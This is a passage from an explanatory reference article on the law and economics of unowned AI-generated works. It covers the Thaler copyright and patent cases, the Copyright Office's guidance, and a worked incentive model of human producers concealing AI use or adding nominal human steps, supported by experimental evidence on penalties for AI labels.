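# Incentive effects of leaving autonomous AI outputs unowned

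## When an AI output belongs to nobody

Copyright and patent law give the creator of a new work or invention a temporary right to stop other people from using it without permission. In the United States and many other countries, a work must have a human author to be protected by copyright, a rule called the human authorship requirement. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a picture, song, article or computer program and no person decides the content, the result therefore has no copyright. Patent law in these countries has a similar rule, under which an AI system cannot be an inventor.

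Leaving autonomous AI outputs unowned changes incentives. A publisher may earn more from a machine-written book if buyers and rivals believe a person wrote it. A studio may add a human step to an automatic process mainly so that it can own the result. Investors may put less money into autonomous systems, or more if they expect to profit from material that nobody can own.

Autonomous output is text, images, music, code or inventions that an AI system produces without a human deciding the content. Output is unowned when nobody holds a copyright or patent on it, so anyone who has a copy may use it. In the United States the two categories mostly overlap, but an image can be unowned even if a person typed the request for it. A few countries' statutes give some autonomous output an owner.

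### What an owner can stop

Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, notes, lines or code, but not the idea behind them. Its owner can stop others from copying the work and from basing new works on it, such as a translation or a film, but has no claim against somebody who independently writes the same thing. The US government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) explains that the right does not depend on registration, but that the owner of an American work generally cannot sue until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The right usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an employee creates something on the job, the law considers the employer the author.

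A patent is stronger but shorter. It covers the invention itself, such as a device, a chemical compound or a process, and the patent's owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention even if they worked it out for themselves. It generally lasts 20 years from the application. To get one, the applicant must convince an examiner that the invention is new and not obvious, and must publish how it works.

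Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, for as long as the holder takes reasonable care to keep it secret. The holder can sue a person who steals the information or leaks it in breach of a duty, but not a rival who discovers it independently or by taking apart a product bought in a shop. Contract protection is narrower still, since a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a subscriber breaks a website's terms by republishing its pictures, the site can sue the subscriber but usually has no contract claim against a stranger who reuses the copies.

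Copyright requires a human author and patents require a human inventor, so an output generated autonomously by AI gets neither of these rights, which can be enforced against strangers. Trade secrets and contracts can still protect it because they require no human creator, but they depend on secrecy or agreement.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The leading American case began with the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who built a generative AI system he named the Creativity Machine. It produced a picture that he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Thaler applied to register the copyright on 3 November 2018, according to Fox Rothschild's *A.I. Artwork Not Copyrightable* (2022), though the appeals court later gave the date as 19 May 2019. He listed the Creativity Machine as the author and, because he owned it, himself as the claimant. He added that the machine had created the work autonomously.

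Based on those entries, the US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had created it. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider, each time confirming that an AI had generated the work on its own. He argued that requiring a human author was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute. He also argued that he should own the picture as an employer owns an employee's work. The Office's Review Board issued its final refusal on 14 February 2022, noting that he had no contract with the machine.

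Thaler sued, and lost in a federal district court in 2023. In court he argued for the first time that he had instructed and directed the AI himself, the opposite of what he had told the Copyright Office, and the judge held that he had raised the point too late.

On 18 March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit also ruled against Thaler, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Judge Millett based her reasoning on the Copyright Act of 1976 as a whole. The Act never defines "author", but its provisions are written for somebody with a lifespan, heirs, a nationality, a signature and intentions, and they treat machines as tools. She did not make any single attribute the test. The capacity to own property, for example, cannot be what makes an author, because married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books while legally barred from owning it. She also relied on the practice of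 the Copyright Office, whose written rules had required a human origin since 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act. Thaler's argument from employment failed because an employer is only "considered" the author, and a human must still have made the work.

The court did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, in which case Congress could not change the rule. It also did not decide whether Thaler was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had given up that argument before the Copyright Office. The holding therefore covers only a work whose claimant declares, as Thaler did, that no human made it. An applicant who claimed to have directed the machine would have raised a different question, and Millett stressed that people who create with the help of AI can still obtain copyright.

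Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on 9 October 2025, arguing that the appeals court's ruling would discourage investment in creative AI. Sauer and colleagues replied that this vastly overstated the importance of a case about one unusual application. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) describes two briefs that asked the Court to hear the case, one from university professors who wanted a reversal and one from two conservative organisations that wanted the rule confirmed. The Court refused on 2 March 2026, without comment. The refusal expresses no view on the merits, but it leaves the appeals court's ruling in place. That ruling does not bind courts in other circuits, but the Copyright Office applies the same human authorship requirement to every application in the country.

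### Works that mix human and machine contributions

Far more people use AI by typing a request and working on what comes back, which Thaler said he had not done. The main statement of American policy on their works is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), published after the Office received more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright. The Office concluded that prompts, the instructions a user gives a system, do not by themselves make the user the author of the output, because a prompt conveys an idea, which copyright does not cover, and the system determines how to express it.

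To illustrate the gap, the Office gave Google's Gemini a long prompt for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so Gemini supplied them. It also added an incongruous human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a much different picture. One prompt on one system is hardly a test, and the Office limited its conclusion to the technology then generally available, accepting that tools giving users finer control might call for a different answer.

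Some commenters objected that a user who revises a prompt until the image is right is like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, instead compared the user to a gambler who spins a roulette wheel until a good number comes up. The Copyright Office agreed with the Guild. In its view, each new prompt produces another set of results to choose from but gives the user no more control over any of them, and copyright rewards original expression, not effort.

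A person can still own a good deal of a mixed work. If an artist feeds in a drawing and it remains visible in the output, the artist keeps copyright in what is visible. The Office registered an image by Kris Kashtanova on that basis, excluding the realistic lighting and three-dimensional detail that the AI had added. Copyright also covers a person's creative changes to an output and their creative selection or arrangement of several outputs. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office accepted a claim to the text and to the author's arrangement of words and pictures, but not to the individual images, which the image generator Midjourney had produced. A film with AI-generated backgrounds is also copyrightable, even though the backgrounds on their own are not.

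This protection is thin. Someone who reproduced the whole comic would infringe its copyright, but if the Copyright Office drew the line correctly, someone who printed a single panel image on a T-shirt would not. The Office decides case by case how much human input is enough for copyright, and it expects applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount.

### The rule for inventions

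Thaler put the same question to patent law with another of his systems, DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). He credited it with inventing a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention and a drinks container based on fractal geometry, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022). He named it as the sole inventor on both applications, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused them. In August 2022 the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The court reasoned that the Patent Act describes inventors as "individuals", a noun that ordinarily means human beings, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022). Thaler argued that patents on machine-made inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure,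 but the judges found this speculative and without any basis in the statute, according to the patent-law blog IP Update. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, in 2023.

An inventor may use AI, however. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) replaced guidance from February 2024 and confirmed that the same legal standard applies to all inventions, with or without AI. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* summarizes that standard as requiring a natural person to have formed a definite and complete idea of the invention. If nobody did, the applicant has no one to name as inventor and cannot get a valid patent. If a person did, the patent covers everything it claims, so patents offer no equivalent of the thin copyright in a comic book's layout.

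The U.S. Copyright Office found that human authorship is the common starting point abroad, but in 2023 a Beijing court recognised as an author a man who had used more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. A British statute assigns computer-generated works with no human author to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. Most patent offices require a human inventor, although South Africa's issued a patent naming the AI system DABUS as inventor in 2021, as Jones Day notes.

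### How far "unowned" reaches

Calling an output unowned means only that nobody has an exclusive right in it. The person who generated it may still keep it on a private disk, sell copies, charge for access, or show it only to customers who sign an agreement. Sauer and colleagues acknowledged that Thaler's ownership of the Creativity Machine might make him the owner of any physical copies it produced. Even so, he could not stop a buyer's friend from photographing a print and selling posters of it.

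Treating an AI output as unowned does not remove other people's rights. If an AI system reproduces a recognisable passage from a living novelist's book, the novelist's copyright still covers that passage, whoever typed the prompt. Copyright can also protect the AI system's code, even when anyone may use its outputs.

Unowned output falls within the public domain, which is all material free of exclusive rights. In some cases the rights expired, as with Jane Austen's novels, and in others no right ever arose. Public domain status does not guarantee access, since an unpublished image can be free of copyright but available only to the person who holds the file. A commons, by contrast, is a resource that a group shares. Some commons are open to all without rules, as ocean fishing was for much of history. Others have rules that the users follow, such as a limit on how many animals each household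 may graze on the village pasture. An unowned image becomes part of an open commons when somebody publishes it on the open web.

### The bargain behind exclusive rights

An image is what economists call a nonrival good because, unlike a pasture, it can be used by one person without leaving less for anyone else. Once a nonrival good exists, the most useful price for it is close to the cost of one more copy, because a higher price turns away people who would cost almost nothing to serve. That price, however, does not cover the cost of making the good.

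A creator pays a fixed cost *F* once to create a work, then a cost *c* for each copy. A creator who sells *q* copies at price *p* breaks even only if (*p* − *c*) × *q* is at least *F*. When anybody may copy the work, rivals who never paid *F* push the price down towards *c*, so (*p* − *c*) × *q* shrinks towards zero. A creator who foresees this may not start. Millett drew on an earlier Supreme Court case that described the purpose of copyright as "to encourage the production of works that others might reproduce more cheaply."

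Suppose that a writer spends $40,000 worth of time on a repair manual and that each electronic copy costs 10 cents to deliver. Five thousand readers would pay $10 for it and another five thousand would pay $4. With an exclusive right, the writer earns the most by charging $10, which brings in $49,500 above copying costs and covers the $40,000. The second group goes without, although each of them values the manual at $3.90 more than a copy costs, so $19,500 of value is lost. Under copyright, society accepts this kind of loss so that the manual gets written, and the loss is limited because the right expires.

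If an AI system produced an equally good manual for $50, an owner would still charge $10 and shut out the same five thousand readers, but the right would now induce only $50 of spending. Without any right, the producer would recover the $50 from six sales at $10, if those came before the first imitator appeared. Xiyin Tang and colleagues made this argument to the Copyright Office, saying that producers of AI works can compete with copyists without legal protection. Other commenters replied that protection would encourage more works and so benefit the public. The Office concluded that nobody had made the case for new rights in AI-generated material.

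Part of that debate concerned whether machines need incentives at all. Millett observed that the Creativity Machine does not respond to them, but people decide whether to build such a system, run it, check what it produces and bring the result to market. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Office that the hope of copyright in outputs drives very little or no innovation in generative AI. This is one firm's testimony about developing the tools, and it is weaker evidence about expensive uses of them. The calculation for the $50 manual holds only while *F* is small. A film that takes editors months to assemble from thousands of generated shots has a large fixed cost even if no person drew a frame, and so does a machine-designed drug that must pass clinical trials.

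## How a missing right changes a producer's choices

The producer of the repair manual only had to decide whether to write it. An illustrator or songwriter also decides whether to use AI and, if so, whether to disclose it. Copyright affects these decisions because it changes how much the finished work can earn.

Yang and Zhang built a mathematical model of such decisions in *Generative AI and Copyright* (2024, revised December 2025). The model also includes an AI company that decides how much to invest in a better system, but the creators' choices can be studied separately.

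### By hand, with AI, or not at all

Each creator in the model can make one work, which turns out either good or worthless. Buyers value a good work at 1, which could stand for $1,000. A creator's skill, *x*, is the chance that a work they make by hand turns out good. Yang and Zhang spread creators evenly from 0 to 1 in skill, so a tenth of them have a skill below 0.1.

Copyright lets the creator collect a share β of a good work's value, and buyers keep the rest. If β is 0.6, a good work earns $600. Working by hand costs *cH*, which is mostly time, and the example sets it at 0.3, or $300. The expected payoff from working by hand is therefore

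β*x* − *cH*.

Using AI changes a creator's chance of success, income and cost. The chance that the work is good becomes *A* = λ*X* + (1 − λ)*x*, where *x* is the creator's skill and *X* is the quality of the AI system, both from 0 to 1, and λ is the system's weight in the result. If *X* is 0.7 and λ is 0.6, a creator with no skill makes a good work 42 per cent of the time, and a perfect creator 82 per cent. The creator's remaining effort costs *cA*, here 0.05 or $50, and using the system costs *p*, here zero.

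The law enters through φ, the protection ratio. This is the share of a human work's protected income that openly declared AI output of equal quality can earn. If φ is 0.5, a good AI work earns $300 instead of $600. The expected payoff from using AI is

φβ*A* − *cA* − *p*.

Yang and Zhang keep φ above zero even where the law does not protect AI work, because a creator can still sell it, for instance directly to a publisher. Nobody has measured φ directly. But Li and colleagues, cited by Yang and Zhang, found that prices for AI art projects on large freelancing platforms fell by about 32 per cent after a US court ruled that such art could not be copyrighted. If lost protection caused the whole fall, φ in that market would be about 0.68.

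The values of β, λ and the two costs come from Yang and Zhang's charts, while those of *X* and φ were chosen for this reference. All of them are illustrative rather than estimated, so the example shows how the choices fit together but cannot predict how many people will make each one.

An extra 0.1 of skill adds $60 to a creator's expected payoff from working by hand but only $12 to the payoff from using AI, because the system does much of the work and the law halves the income from AI work. A creator with no skill loses $300 by hand and makes $76 with AI. Because the payoff by hand starts lower and rises faster with skill, it overtakes the payoff from AI at most once.

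In the example, AI and handwork both pay about $170 at a skill of 0.78. Everyone below that level uses AI, and the most skilled 22 per cent work by hand.

The model can also have a group of the least skilled producers, who make nothing because even with AI their work would not earn back its cost. This group is empty in the example but appears when φ is low. The table gives the range of skill for each choice as φ changes, with everything else held constant.

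| φ | Make nothing | Use AI | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | below 0.50 | nobody | above 0.50 |
| 0.15 | below 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.51 | above 0.51 |
| 0.30 | nobody | below 0.62 | above 0.62 |
| 0.50 | nobody | below 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| 0.75 | nobody | everybody | nobody |

Weaker protection for AI work lowers the upper boundary, because skilled creators go back to working by hand. When φ falls below about 0.20, weaker protection also raises the lower boundary, because the least skilled creators give up. Buyers lose works only from the creators who give up, since those who go back to working by hand still supply them.

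The change of method does not always produce a better work. In the example, a creator with a skill of 0.70 succeeds equally often with AI and by hand. If φ is 0.30, creators with skills between 0.62 and 0.70 work by hand, although AI would give them a slightly better chance of success at a sixth of the cost.

If AI companies must pay a fee for each human work they use to train their systems, a good handmade work earns that fee as well as its sales. With a fee of $100 on every good work, the boundary in the example falls from 0.78 to 0.65. Yang and Zhang point out that a high fee can defeat its purpose, because the AI company then buys less or stops buying.

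### Telling AI work from human work

All of this depends on Yang and Zhang's explicit assumption that AI work and human work can be told apart. Otherwise, a creator could use AI and still collect the full β. They consider the assumption reasonable because China requires labels on AI content, California has passed a disclosure law, detection tools are improving, and a government could punish false claims as fraud. They leave imperfect detection to later research.

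In *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, ed., 2025), Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, economists advising the US Copyright Office, point out that copyright registration relies on applicants to report their own use of AI. Applicants have reason to be honest only if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the consequences, is large enough. If nothing about a work reveals its origin, that chance may be close to zero. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, explains that producers have a motive to hide the AI's role because they may lose the copyright, and the income that depends on it, if they disclose it.

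### Concealing the AI's role

The rest of the analysis is this reference's own extension of Yang and Zhang's model. It also lets a creator who uses AI conceal the AI's role or add a human step to qualify for copyright.

Concealment means presenting AI output as human work, by a false statement or by silence where disclosure is due or expected. It does not create a copyright. It pays because buyers, rivals and officials treat the work as if it had one, so the creator collects β instead of φβ. Against that stands the expected penalty, *E*, which is the chance that somebody finds out multiplied by the loss that follows. The payoff is

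β*A* − *cA* − *p* − *E*.

The costs of making the work are the same whether the creator discloses or conceals, so they cancel out of the comparison. Concealing beats disclosing when

*E* < (1 − φ)β*A*.

The right-hand side is the income that a creator gives up by being honest about using AI. In the example it runs from $126 for a creator with no skill to $246 for one with perfect skill. An expected penalty of 0.1, or $100, is below even the lowest of these, so every AI user conceals. With that penalty, concealment also pays better than working by hand, even for the most skilled, so nobody works by hand any more. The next table gives the outcome for this and higher penalties.

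| Expected penalty | Use AI and disclose | Use AI and conceal | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | nobody | everybody | nobody |
| 0.15 | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |
| 0.20 | below 0.62 | 0.62 to 0.84 | above 0.84 |
| 0.22 | below 0.78 | nobody | above 0.78 |

With a penalty of 0.20, most of the people who conceal (those between 0.62 and 0.78) would otherwise have used AI openly, and the rest (those between 0.78 and 0.84) would have worked by hand. Concealment therefore hides the origin of some works and changes how others are made. It ends at a penalty of 0.22, where the group's lower and upper limits meet.

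In this example, concealment mainly hurts buyers. When everyone is honest, 64 of every 100 works are good, and buyers keep an average of $393 of value per work after paying for it. When everyone conceals at a penalty of 0.10, 62 of every 100 works are good, but buyers keep only $248 because they pay $600 for good AI works that would have cost them $300. Average production costs fall from $104 to $50, which more than makes up for the lost good works, so society as a whole comes out slightly ahead by this count, and the gain goes to producers.

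The size of the loss on discovery matters as much as the chance of discovery. If a creator who is found out merely falls back to the income an honest AI user would have had, the loss is no larger than the gain from concealing and comes only some of the time, so concealment pays unless discovery is certain. A creator with a skill of 0.7 gains $210 by concealing. If one concealer in four is found out, the loss has to reach $840 to cancel that gain, twice what the work could be expected to earn in total. Removing the copyright is therefore not enough by itself to deter concealment.

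McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, reach a similar condition from the buyers' side. They argue that a "human-made" label can be trusted only if a false claim costs an AI producer more than the premium buyers pay for human work, and honest proof costs a human producer less than that premium. Here the income lost by disclosing AI use takes the place of the premium. Because that loss grows with the quality of the work, a middling penalty makes labels reliable on weak works but not on strong ones. If creators in the example had to spend $50 documenting that they worked by hand, and nobody could conceal AI use, the boundary for handwork would rise from 0.78 to 0.89 and half of those working by hand would switch to AI.

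*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that a similar pattern holds in academic research, where scholars have little reason to hide their use of AI in minor work and the most reason to under-report it in work that could define a career. The argument concerns reputation, not copyright, and it is based on reasoning about incentives, without a count of cases. The pattern could be weaker than the model implies, because successful works attract more scrutiny. If the chance of discovery rose in step with quality, the temptation to hide AI use would no longer be greater for better work.

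In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) present a formal model of creators concealing AI use on platforms such as YouTube. Creators who disclose lose the regard of viewers who dislike AI content, and copyright is not a factor. Creators differ in how much of a work's value their audience still credits once it carries an AI label. The platform's detector makes mistakes, and a creator it exposes loses some trust and pays a penalty.

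This example applies their formulas to the values used in their charts, including a detector that is right 60 per cent of the time. If AI matches human quality at half the cost and the platform charges no penalty, creators work by hand when their audiences credit a labelled work with less than 51 per cent of its value. They use AI and conceal it between 51 and 77 per cent, and label it honestly above 77 per cent. Skill does not affect these choices, but the concealers again fall between those who disclose and those who work by hand. In both models, concealment attracts creators who would lose a lot by disclosing their AI use but even more by working by hand.

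Wu and colleagues also let the platform choose the penalty, which the extension above treats as given. The platform takes a commission on what creators earn, so it profits from valuable content. While AI content is poor, it sets a penalty high enough to prevent concealment, but it removes the penalty once AI content is good enough. A rule that leaves enforcement to platforms may therefore go unenforced as the technology improves.

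### Adding a human step

A producer can also try to qualify for copyright openly, by paying an editor to alter each image or rearrange the results. Suppose that this costs *k* and succeeds with a chance *s*. If it succeeds, the work earns the full β, and if it fails, the work earns φβ as before. The payoff is

φβ*A* + *s*(1 − φ)β*A* − *cA* − *p* − *k*,

and the step is worth taking when

*k* < *s*(1 − φ)β*A*.

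Copyright is worth $210 to the creator with a skill of 0.7. An editing step that secures it four times in five is therefore worth up to $168, and one that secures it half the time is worth up to $105. These sums would pay only for ownership. If the editing also improved the work, the creator would earn something from it even without copyright, so some of it would happen anyway. Editing that has little effect on the work is nominal human involvement, a step that exists mainly to satisfy the rule.

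A cheap step that is likely to succeed can be more attractive than every alternative. In the example, if the step costs $50 and succeeds 80% of the time, every creator chooses it over disclosing, working by hand, or concealing at an expected penalty of 0.20. If it costs $100 and succeeds half the time, and concealment is impossible, only creators with skills between 0.62 and 0.81 choose it.

Producers conceal the AI's role or add a human, depending on which costs less. For the creator with a skill of 0.7, adding a human costs $92, which is $50 for the step itself plus $42 for the one-in-five risk of losing the $210. Adding a human is therefore the better choice once the expected penalty for concealment exceeds $92. Stricter enforcement can move producers from concealment to hiring without bringing back any handwork.

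It is hard for a producer to know in advance whether a copyright claim will succeed. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, note that most countries have not settled how much human input a work needs to be protected, and that a work made partly with AI may be protected in one country but not in another. In the United States, protection can also differ between elements of the same work, as it did for the text and images of *Zarya of the Dawn*.

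That also complicates φ, which the model treats as one number for a whole work. A song whose value lies mostly in a human voice can earn nearly full income even if anyone may reuse its AI-generated drums. A stock photograph generated in one go has no protected part to support its income. The song's producer therefore has less to gain than the photograph's from concealing the use of AI or adding a human step.

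### What the model leaves out

Yang and Zhang assume that buyers judge a work only by its quality, but note that their main results would still hold if buyers valued AI work at some fraction of human work. This has the same effect as lowering φ. If buyers pay 20 per cent less for work they know to be AI-made, a φ of 0.5 becomes 0.4. In the example, the boundary for handwork then falls from 0.78 to 0.70 if nobody can conceal AI use. For a creator with a skill of 0.7, the gain from concealing it rises from $210 to $252. Buyers' dislike of AI work therefore encourages honest creators to work by hand, but also gives dishonest ones more reason to lie.

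Each creator also sells only one work at a time, so nobody has a reputation to protect. Reputation can greatly increase the expected penalty, but only for someone with honest income to lose. For example, an illustrator with a skill of 0.7 might have ten handmade pictures still to sell, all of which buyers would treat as AI work after a scandal. The illustrator would lose $2,100 in expected income on those pictures, so a 10 per cent chance of discovery is enough to cancel the $210 gained by concealing that one picture was made with AI. A producer who uses AI for everything and sells under a new name each month would lose only the chance to go on concealing this under the old name, which an honest producer never had.

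Limiting each creator to one work leaves out AI's other advantage, which is volume. Somebody who can make a hundred pictures with AI in the time that one takes by hand will compare the income from the whole batch with the income from the single picture, and may prefer AI even with very little protection for each picture. The limit probably makes handwork look more attractive than it is wherever buyers will take large numbers of similar works. It also leaves out a risk for people who conceal their use of AI, since a hundred pictures in a week are harder to pass off as one person's work.

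## Why producers present AI output as human work

Work that people know to be AI-made tends to earn less, partly because it has no copyright and rivals are free to copy it. Some buyers also think less of a picture or a story once they learn that a machine made it. If a client or platform forbids AI, a seller who admits to using it can lose the job. A law that gave AI output an owner would deal with the copying, but it would not change buyers' tastes or make clients lift their bans.

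The evidence is uneven. Researchers have repeatedly measured buyers' dislike of AI work, and freelancers have described how they handle their clients' rules. For the copyright motive, there is a plausible argument and an estimate of how far prices fell after a court ruling, but apparently no one has studied whether the copyright rule makes people hide their use of AI.

### Noti-Victor's argument

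In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Jacob Noti-Victor, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, argues that producers of books, films and music have several financial reasons to hide their use of AI, and that copyright law is partly responsible. Applicants who disclose AI use to the Copyright Office get a smaller claim or none, so most will have a motive to hide it from the Office, according to *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the article.

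A producer could in principle disclose its use of AI to the Copyright Office but not to its audience. Noti-Victor points out that this is difficult in practice, because the Office has begun to list registrations that mention AI-generated material, and anyone can search them. A producer that fears its audience's reaction therefore has an extra reason to mislead the Office.

His main example is *Secret Invasion*, Marvel Studios' June 2023 television series. The opening credits drew little attention until the director said that AI had generated the images. Many people then called it unethical for a wealthy studio to use AI while Hollywood was in dispute over its effects on actors' and writers' jobs, and others called the images lazy. According to Noti-Victor, Marvel responded that AI was only one of the tools its artists had used and that no artist had lost a job.

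The Marvel episode illustrates the taste motive much better than the copyright motive. The complaints were about jobs and artistic merit, and Marvel had little copyright to gain from silence because only the AI-generated imagery was free for others to copy. Marvel also didn't keep the secret for long, since the director volunteered it. The backlash gives other studios a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

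How much a seller loses without copyright depends on how the work makes money. AI art projects still sold for about two-thirds of their former price after a US ruling denied AI art copyright, so Noti-Victor overstates the loss in writing that unprotected content essentially cannot be monetised.

### Who loses by not owning the work

An illustrator who draws a picture for a company newsletter is paid once, on delivery. The picture is out of date in a month, and neither the illustrator nor the company would sue anyone for reusing it. A stock photo library, however, earns money by licensing the same picture to hundreds of customers, who would have no reason to pay if they could lawfully copy it from one another. Music publishers and film studios also depend on licences.

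In the worked example, the creator with a skill of 0.7 expects to earn $420 from an AI work that passes as human. Suppose buyers pay 20 per cent less for work they know is AI-made, and licensing income also halves when there is no copyright. The table shows what this creator would gain by concealing the AI's role, before any penalty.

| Situation | Sells once to one client | Licenses to many customers |
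|---|---|---|
| Buyers dislike AI work, and nobody owns it | $84 | $252 |
| Buyers dislike AI work, but the creator owns it | $84 | $84 |
| Buyers do not mind AI work, and nobody owns it | $0 | $210 |

Changing the ownership rule would remove two-thirds of the licensor's gain from concealment and none of the illustrator's. These figures are illustrative, but the change would generally reduce the licensor's gain more than the illustrator's. If the human authorship requirement drives concealment, its effect should be greatest among sellers who rely on licence income and would go to court to protect it.

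Sellers also have to know the rule before it can influence them. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2025) describes an AI art competition with 432 members of the public, some of whom made images while others judged them. Participants were most likely to give authorship, and the right to display and copy an image, to the person who had used the AI and to the artists whose work had trained it. They said who should have these rights, not who does, so this is only indirect evidence of what people believe the law to be. A hobbyist who assumes that whoever typed the prompt owns the picture has no copyright reason to hide the AI. A film studio's lawyers know the rule, which again suggests that large licensors are the most likely to have the motive.

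### Rating the same work under different labels

Researchers can isolate audience taste by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they tell people about its origin. Copyright plays no part in these experiments, so any difference in ratings comes from the label.

For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Readers rated a text lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or that a person had written it with AI's help. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news item from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective and describing the AI in more human terms, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. They ran the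 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

AI labels also lower people's ratings of work other than writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people liked identical paintings less, and rated them less beautiful, novel and meaningful, when the label credited AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews similar results for music and news headlines, and notes that labels lowered ratings even when participants said they could not tell the works apart. The usual explanation is that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a human maker.

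The size of the penalty varies a good deal. In *Where does the bias begin?*, an experiment on art, people whose attention was under heavy load rated works labeled as human-made only slightly higher than works labeled as AI-made (5.39 versus 5.27). The gap was about four times larger when they could judge deliberately. A buyer choosing a painting for the living room may therefore care more about its origin than someone scrolling past it.

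*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for labelling very short stories as AI-written. Each of 254 people read one of two 200-word stories, both written by Anthropic's Claude, and credited to a human author, to the AI or to nobody. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to detect small effects, and the gap of about 4 per cent between the human and AI labels is close to the 6.2 per cent in the much larger series. Stories with no label had the lowest average rating, so the study gives no sign that sellers would gain by leaving the author unstated. The label did change readers' estimates of how long the story had taken to write, which were about two and a half hours for the "human" story and six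 minutes for the "AI" story.

Lower ratings matter to a seller only if they reduce sales. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested this with real money. Its 654 American participants read the opening of a story GPT-4 wrote in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half learned that ChatGPT had. The researchers then stopped the story and asked each person how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

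Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered almost exactly as much money and work as the other readers. The difference in money was 0.2 cents, or about 1 per cent. Even the roughly 36 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so. The stakes were tiny, and participants were already halfway through the story, so the result may not apply to someone deciding whether to buy a novel. But it does show that surveys can exaggerate how much buyers will pay for human authorship.

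Advertising provides a contrary result, with a much larger loss measured in real behaviour. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which disclosing the AI's involvement lowered the share of people who clicked on an advertisement by about 31.5 per cent. But an advertisement depends on trust in a product, and viewers may take the label as a warning about the product as well as the picture.

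If buyers paid 6.2 per cent less for AI work, matching the drop in readers' ratings, the creator with a skill of 0.7 would gain only $26 by hiding the AI, compared with $210 if the only loss from disclosing it were the missing copyright. A preference for human work could still explain a lot of concealment, because $26 is enough of a motive when the chance of discovery is close to zero. It also gives every seller a reason to hide the AI, including those who would never sue anyone.

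Producers who hide their use of AI can still lose buyers, because buyers form their own suspicions. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. The type of image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But participants who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want it, even when the image was a real photograph. People who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect AI, which could explain part of the gap.

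### What readers choose when they do not know

Dislike of an AI label might be reasonable if AI work were usually worse. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers with graduate training in fiction wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. Then 28 readers with the same training and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing which came from a machine.

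When the AI systems worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on one author's complete works. They estimated that a trained reader would now pick the AI excerpt as the better written 58 per cent of the time, and a general reader 70 per cent. Detection software recognised 97 per cent of the earlier AI text but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned model's text.

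These results strengthen the taste motive in one respect, because a seller with a fine-tuned system can offer text that many readers prefer when they do not know it is AI output. Training the system and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, not counting the human work needed to turn the text into a publishable book. No reader saw a label, so the study cannot show how much of the preference would survive one. A large advantage in quality might outweigh a 6 per cent penalty, in which case honest sellers could do well too. The excerpts were also short, and the same readers might judge a whole novel differently.

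### What freelancers disclose, and why

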